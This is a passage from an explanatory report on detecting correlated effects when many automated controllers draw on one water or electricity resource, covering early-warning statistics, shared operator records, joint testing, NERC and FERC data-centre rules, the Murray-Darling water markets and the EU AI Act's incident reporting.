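Field evidence on how water-level control affects ecosystem recovery is limited. *Vegetation Cover Dynamics and Resilience to Climatic and Hydrological Disturbances* compared satellite records of wet meadows in a seasonal floodplain. The average autocorrelation was 0.47 at lakes with controlled water levels and 0.39 at lakes connected to the natural flow, which suggests that meadows at the controlled lakes recovered more slowly. The lakes may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show that either group was near a tipping point.

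### Several controllers on one resource

None of these studies tested early-warning signals with several automated controllers acting on one ecosystem. The drone experiments had one controller per aircraft, and the 2015 simulations had one manager per ecosystem. The canal gates from the theory section show why the results may not carry over to several controllers. Each gate corrected 30% of the same error, so with random shocks added, the error under $n$ gates has an autocorrelation of $1 - 0.3n$.

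| Gates | Autocorrelation | Variance, in multiples of $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 2.78 |
| 7 | −1.1 | unstable |

In a heavily automated canal, the danger is overshooting, and the autocorrelation approaches −1 as the overshooting grows. An alarm designed to detect slow recovery would miss this because it triggers only when the autocorrelation is close to +1. The variance would fall at first and eventually rise. A monitor for such a canal should therefore detect changes in both directions.

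Evidence of slow recovery can also be split across the records of several controllers. If a resource weakens so that $f$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, four adaptive controllers could mask the change by each raising its correction by 0.05. Each owner would see a small adjustment, and no one could add up all four unless the operators shared their data.

Researchers could test this with little extra work by using existing simulations. In the shared electricity reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built, they could add random variation to the inflow, raise demand slowly past the maximum sustainable yield and calculate the autocorrelation of both the reserve and the agents' requests. They could then repeat the runs with one, four and sixteen controllers, at the same total demand, to see whether the warning weakens with more controllers.

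## Shared records and monitoring across operators

In the invented basin's dry week, three numbers would have been enough for a warning, but nobody had all three. The power company had the turbine scheduler's planned release outside the evening peak, the farms' controllers had the farms' withdrawal, and the city had its own withdrawal.

An operator usually knows what its own system did and can often measure the resource nearby. If a river drops, those readings don't show whether dry weather or a neighbour's pump caused it. They also don't show what the neighbours plan to do tomorrow, or whether the neighbours' software has the same settings as the operator's own.

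### What a joint monitor would record

| Record | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Actions, with synchronised times | Which valves opened before the pressure fell and which opened afterwards |
| State of the resource | Whether the water that a farm saves stays in the river |
| Software and model versions | Half the pumps on a canal received the same update last night |
| Default settings and protection limits | Every pump restarts ten minutes after the power returns |
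| Planned actions | Wednesday's release will not cover the farms, the city and the fish |

Investigators can put events in order only if errors in the operators' clocks are smaller than the gaps between the events. In the Iberian blackout, two of the large losses of generation occurred about a second apart, so fractions of a second mattered. For a river, a clock that is off by a minute would be accurate enough. Monthly readings, like those in the New Jersey sprinkler trial, are too infrequent to show that a one-day stoppage took place.

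Logs should also include commands that equipment couldn't carry out, such as a call for more flow from a pump already at full power, and any time a person overrode the controller. Otherwise the record will understate demand during a shortage.

Shared settings and plans are most valuable where events happen too fast for anyone to respond. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes data centres cutting their demand within seconds, which leaves grid operators little or no time to react. Live monitoring alone would just record such an event, so engineers have to compare the settings beforehand. On most rivers, where events are slower, a live warning could still be useful.

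### A worked example for a basin

Suppose a city, a food factory and the farms along a canal all draw on one aquifer, which can replace 100 units a year beyond what the river needs. Each user's consumption, excluding water that seeps back into the aquifer, grows by 4% a year. That growth looks unremarkable in that user's own records.

| Year | Farms | City | Factory | Total, as a percentage of replacement |
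|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 94 |
| 3 | 54.1 | 30.3 | 13.0 | 97 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 101 |

If a total above 95% triggers a review, the review starts in year 3, a year before the users begin to overdraw the aquifer. But estimates of recharge are often poor. If recharge is actually 90, the overdraft begins in year 2 and the review comes a year too late. A cautious authority that thought 90 was possible would set the trigger at about 85.

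The water level is a check on what users report. In year 2 the aquifer should gain about 6 units. If measurements show it lost 5, about 11 units are missing from the accounts. Either somebody is pumping without reporting it or the recharge estimate is too high.

Annual totals don't show whether users all draw water at once, so the monitor also needs daily figures. Suppose the canal serves 400 irrigation controllers and, in a smaller unit, each one's daily demand has a standard deviation of 1. The canal can carry 100 of these units more than the average total. A simple measure of correlation is

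$$R = \frac{\text{variance of total demand}}{\text{sum of the controllers' own variances}}$$

If the controllers' demands are unrelated, $R$ is 1. If they vary equally and every pair has a correlation of $c$, then $R = 1 + (n-1)c$, by the variance formula given earlier for $n$ controllers.

| $R$ | Average correlation | Standard deviation of total demand | Days when demand exceeds the canal's capacity |
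|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | practically none |
| 4 | 0.008 | 40 | 1 in 160 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 60 | 1 in 21 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 80 | 1 in 9 |

The table is based on a normal distribution of total demand. If the irrigation district can tolerate an overload on one day in 100, the standard deviation of total demand must stay below about 43. That corresponds to an $R$ of 4.6, which becomes the threshold for a review.

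Measuring the total is much faster than comparing controllers in pairs, which would take more than a century to detect a correlation of 0.01. Among 400 controllers, that correlation raises $R$ to 5. Sixty independent days of data would give an estimate of $R$ with a typical error of about 18%, which is precise enough to distinguish 5 from 1. Hot spells last several days, so consecutive days are not independent and the monitor would need a somewhat longer record.

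The monitor should calculate $R$ twice. The raw value shows whether the canal is at risk, whatever the cause. The second value, calculated after subtracting the demand predicted from the weather, shows whether something other than the weather is synchronising the controllers.

Version records can then narrow down the cause. Suppose the adjusted $R$ rises to 9 after a night of software updates, and 160 of the 400 controllers come from one supplier. If $R$ is 21 within that group and 1 among the other 240, the district knows which supplier to call without reading anyone's code.

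### Testing systems together

Engineers could look for some of these problems before installation by connecting several suppliers' controllers to the same simulated river or canal. To keep its methods private, each supplier could provide a sealed program that takes in readings and returns actions. The pass mark should be based on the condition of the river or canal, such as the lowest flow through the fish habitat, because every controller can meet its own target while the riverbed dries out.

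The simulation should include more controllers than anyone currently plans to install. Adding controllers until the system fails shows how many it can handle beyond those planned. The canal in the theory section would have passed a test with six gates, but a seventh made it unstable.

Testers should also try events that make systems act at the same time, such as a wrong forecast sent to every farm or a power cut followed by a simultaneous restart. They can't test every combination, since ten products form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. They could reasonably start with the products that control the most water and those that depend on the same forecast or cloud provider.

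The result of a review eventually goes out of date. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid planners to review a data centre again if it grows, changes the settings of its electrical equipment or switches to a significantly different use. The same rule would suit irrigation districts. For language-model agents, a new prompt should also count as a change of settings, because Shen and colleagues found that a few words about agents' relations could change how the agents used a shared stock.

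A live trial also includes the people who override the software. The operator could shift one supplier's start times by three hours on randomly chosen days and compare the peaks with those on ordinary days.

Such trials can take a long time. Suppose the daily peak has a standard deviation of 40 units and the shift lowers it by 15. The trial would need about 112 days with the shift and 112 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Together, that is longer than many irrigation seasons. If the operator shifted enough controllers to lower the peak by 40 units, 16 days of each would be enough.

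Pausing a system reveals more about its influence than shifting its timing, but it carries more risk. While an irrigation system is paused, the soil dries out, so the controller waters for longer afterwards and affects the days used for comparison. Pausing systems one at a time can also mislead, because the harm may continue whichever one stops. Pausing them in groups would avoid this mistake.

River managers have already run a similar timing trial, the "bug flows" below Glen Canyon Dam, but it involved only one dam.

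### What power grids now require

The most detailed official requests for this kind of information come from NERC, after data centres in Virginia disconnected together in 2024 and 2025. NERC (2026) says that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand. NERC issued recommendations in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, with seven "essential actions".

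Under the alert, grid companies should collect each data centre's protection settings, the voltage and delay at which it reconnects, and the maximum rate at which its demand can rise or fall. They should study what would happen if many sites cut their demand at the same time, and review any site that changes significantly. Before a new site opens, they should test it with its computers running, if possible at voltages 10% above and below normal, and tell the owners of nearby equipment about the test.

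The remaining actions concern day-to-day operation. Grid companies should prevent ordinary faults from cutting off data centres, install or gain access to fault recorders and share the data, and set up direct communication with the data centres. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance occurs. A river monitor could save storage in the same way by taking hourly readings, and more frequent ones when the water level changes quickly.

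The alert has limited legal force. Companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to take the actions. They can answer that they have no plans to change, as long as they explain why. The alert went only to grid companies, so data-centre owners had no duty to reply.

Mandatory rules for US data-centre companies are on their way. On 16 July 2026, the federal energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until 31 December to submit standards and criteria for registering these companies, because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Patel reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*,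 2026).

The size limit in the rules may leave out smaller sites that matter collectively. NERC's draft registration criteria in May covered sites of 20 megawatts (MW) or more. The standards as written in October would apply from 50 MW (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The 1,500 MW lost in July 2024 came from about 60 connection points, an average of 25 MW each. Some of those may belong to larger sites that the rules would cover, and new data centres tend to be bigger. Still, a limit based on the size of each site is poorly suited to correlated action, because many small users acting together can matter as much as one large one.

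In November, PJM filed its own rules on staying connected through brief disturbances, citing the July 2026 incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM did so without waiting for the second phase of national standards.

The European recommendations are more general. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's panel called for better monitoring of how the grid behaves and closer coordination and data exchange among everyone who runs part of it. The recommendations in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) also cover protection settings, from those of large generators to those of small units on local networks.

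Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain and Portugal had too few synchronised measuring devices for investigators to fully reconstruct the earlier power swings. The publication's conditions for preventing another blackout include a standard way for national and local grid operators to share data after an event.

The investigation also shows how slow it is to collect records after an event. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this scale. The panel started work two weeks after the blackout, but did not publish its factual report until October or its final report until the following March. River authorities would probably take longer if they first had to find out which systems were running and who owned them.

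### The Murray-Darling water markets

The best-documented effort to combine scattered water records is in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, where farmers can buy and sell rights to use water. Trade averaged more than A$1.8 billion a year by the time Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, reported on it in 2021. The ACCC found that informal transfers between neighbours had grown into a complex set of markets without the regulation usual for markets of that size. Many water users didn't trust these markets.

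Nobody had a full record of the trading, so the ACCC assembled one from governments, irrigation companies, exchanges, brokers and investors, covering more than 8 million transactions since 2012. It said this work revealed major weaknesses in the existing information systems. Its 29 recommendations included a single identifier for each trader, used on every trade form, a shared data hub, a ban on market manipulation, stronger insider trading rules and a code of conduct for brokers.

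The inquiry also looked at how trading affects the river. It recommended better metering, better hydrological models, and published plans for delivery shortfalls, which happen when users are entitled to receive more water at one time than the river can carry. Such a shortfall is an interaction effect because it can happen even when every order is lawful and within its owner's allocation.

By 2026 some of the reforms were in force. The ACCC enforces bans on manipulation and insider trading, as well as rules requiring decision-makers to announce and record decisions that affect the water markets. It had proposed that a new agency enforce the rules, but now does so itself. It held public sessions in March and April 2026 to explain them.

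The ACCC's announcement of its findings doesn't mention automated trading, so the case is evidence about missing records in a market run by people and companies, not about trading programs. It does suggest how difficult the problem would be if programs were trading. A trader identifier shows who made a trade but not whether a program chose it. The tags on US futures orders do show this. Conduct rules also wouldn't stop programs that follow them from all ordering water for the same week.

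### Water supply under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. Software that chooses the cheapest hour to pump is much less likely to qualify, and a farm's irrigation scheduler probably doesn't. Possibly none of the four systems in the invented basin would count as high-risk.

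Systems that do qualify must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep those logs for at least six months. The supplier must also monitor how the system performs after sale, and Article 72 requires this to include, where relevant, an analysis of its interaction with other AI systems. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that mentions such interactions. But each supplier carries out its own analysis, and the Act doesn't give it a right to see its competitors' logs.

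These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, and the new date for uses listed in Annex III, including water supply, is 2 December 2027.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment, to national authorities. They will generally have 15 days to report, but only two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Although the reporting duty is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect on water supply before December 2027.

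The Act's definition of an incident may fit interaction effects badly. It refers to an incident or malfunction of *an* AI system, and the supplier reports once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. If ten users overdraw a stock so heavily that the harm would still occur if any one of them stopped, each supplier could sincerely conclude that its system made no difference. However, the Act covers indirect causes, so a regulator could interpret it more broadly. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a high-risk system was active on a resource that suffered serious harm, whatever the supplier believed about the cause.

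### Identifying agents and reporting joint incidents

Language-model agents also complicate shared records because one company can run many copies under one account and change the underlying model without changing the agent's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identifiers that link an agent to information about it and to the person or company responsible for it. It also proposes channels for reporting incidents that involve agents. In a basin, an identifier could link each water withdrawal to an owner, a model version and a set of permissions.

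Work on standards has started but has not produced binding rules. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and it asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may access. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a common framework for reporting incidents in 2025, which governments and companies can use voluntarily.

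Water authorities could adapt such a form by asking which other automated systems were acting on the resource at the time, whether they shared a supplier, model, forecast or default setting, and whether any of them had changed in the preceding month. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, because twenty reports of low pressure on a canal in the same hour point to a common cause, even if each would look like bad luck on its own.

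### Cost, secrecy and authority

Most farms have little digital equipment, so requiring them to keep detailed logs would be expensive and would still miss much of the water use. It would be cheaper to collect records from suppliers whose controllers already report to a central server. In the worked example, one company could provide the data for 160 farms. Everyone else would still need ordinary meters for the comparison of total withdrawals with replacement to work.

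Companies may object that logs reveal trade secrets. The monitor in the example needs each controller's variance, its version number and a few settings, none of which reveals how the software makes decisions. NERC's alert also protects confidential information and provides for an anonymised summary to the federal regulator. However, anonymised summaries can't show which two neighbouring companies have clashing settings, so somebody still has to see the identifiable data.

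Sharing data on planned actions is riskier. If sellers in a water market can see one another's plans, their programs may keep prices high more easily. Staff who know about tomorrow's reservoir release could trade on it, the kind of conduct insider trading rules are meant to prevent. To limit these risks, a regulator could receive the full data immediately and publish only totals after a delay. Live data can also lead users to take more, as it did in Amir and Nannerup's fishery model. The monitor should therefore send its data to the people responsible for the resource, but not necessarily to every controller.

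A shared store of settings would also help an attacker. Someone who learned that three voltage dips within a minute would disconnect most of the data centres in a region could try to cause those dips, and a list of pumps that restart together would be similarly useful. If the monitor couldn't send commands to any controller, a break-in would do less damage, but the attacker could still steal the information. Operators could also make stolen settings less useful by removing the weaknesses they reveal where possible, for example by randomising restart times.

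A monitor that works as designed can still be useless if it raises too many alarms. With 20 indicators checked daily and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, staff would receive about 73 false alarms a year. If an alarm required bad readings on two consecutive days, and errors on successive days were unrelated, they would receive fewer than one a year. Waiting two days for more evidence is reasonable for a slow system such as an aquifer, but far too long for a canal about to overflow. Fast systems therefore need a few alarms tied to physical limits.

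The hardest problem may be deciding who can act on a warning. The grid operator PJM was due to start a registry of large electricity users on 12 October 2026. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators accepted the registry but rejected PJM's rules on which customers to cut off first in a shortage, because that decision belongs to the states. PJM will therefore know where the largest users are but be unable to make them cut back first. River basins often cross several states or countries, so a basin monitor could easily lack the authority to act on what it finds.

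The irrigators of Sheridan County avoided this by agreeing on a legally enforceable limit before the aquifer's decline forced a decision. An agreement about timing could work similarly. The members of the canal district in the example might decide in advance that if $R$ goes above 4.6, the supplier responsible has a week to spread out its controllers' start times, and that the district will set the times itself if the supplier doesn't.
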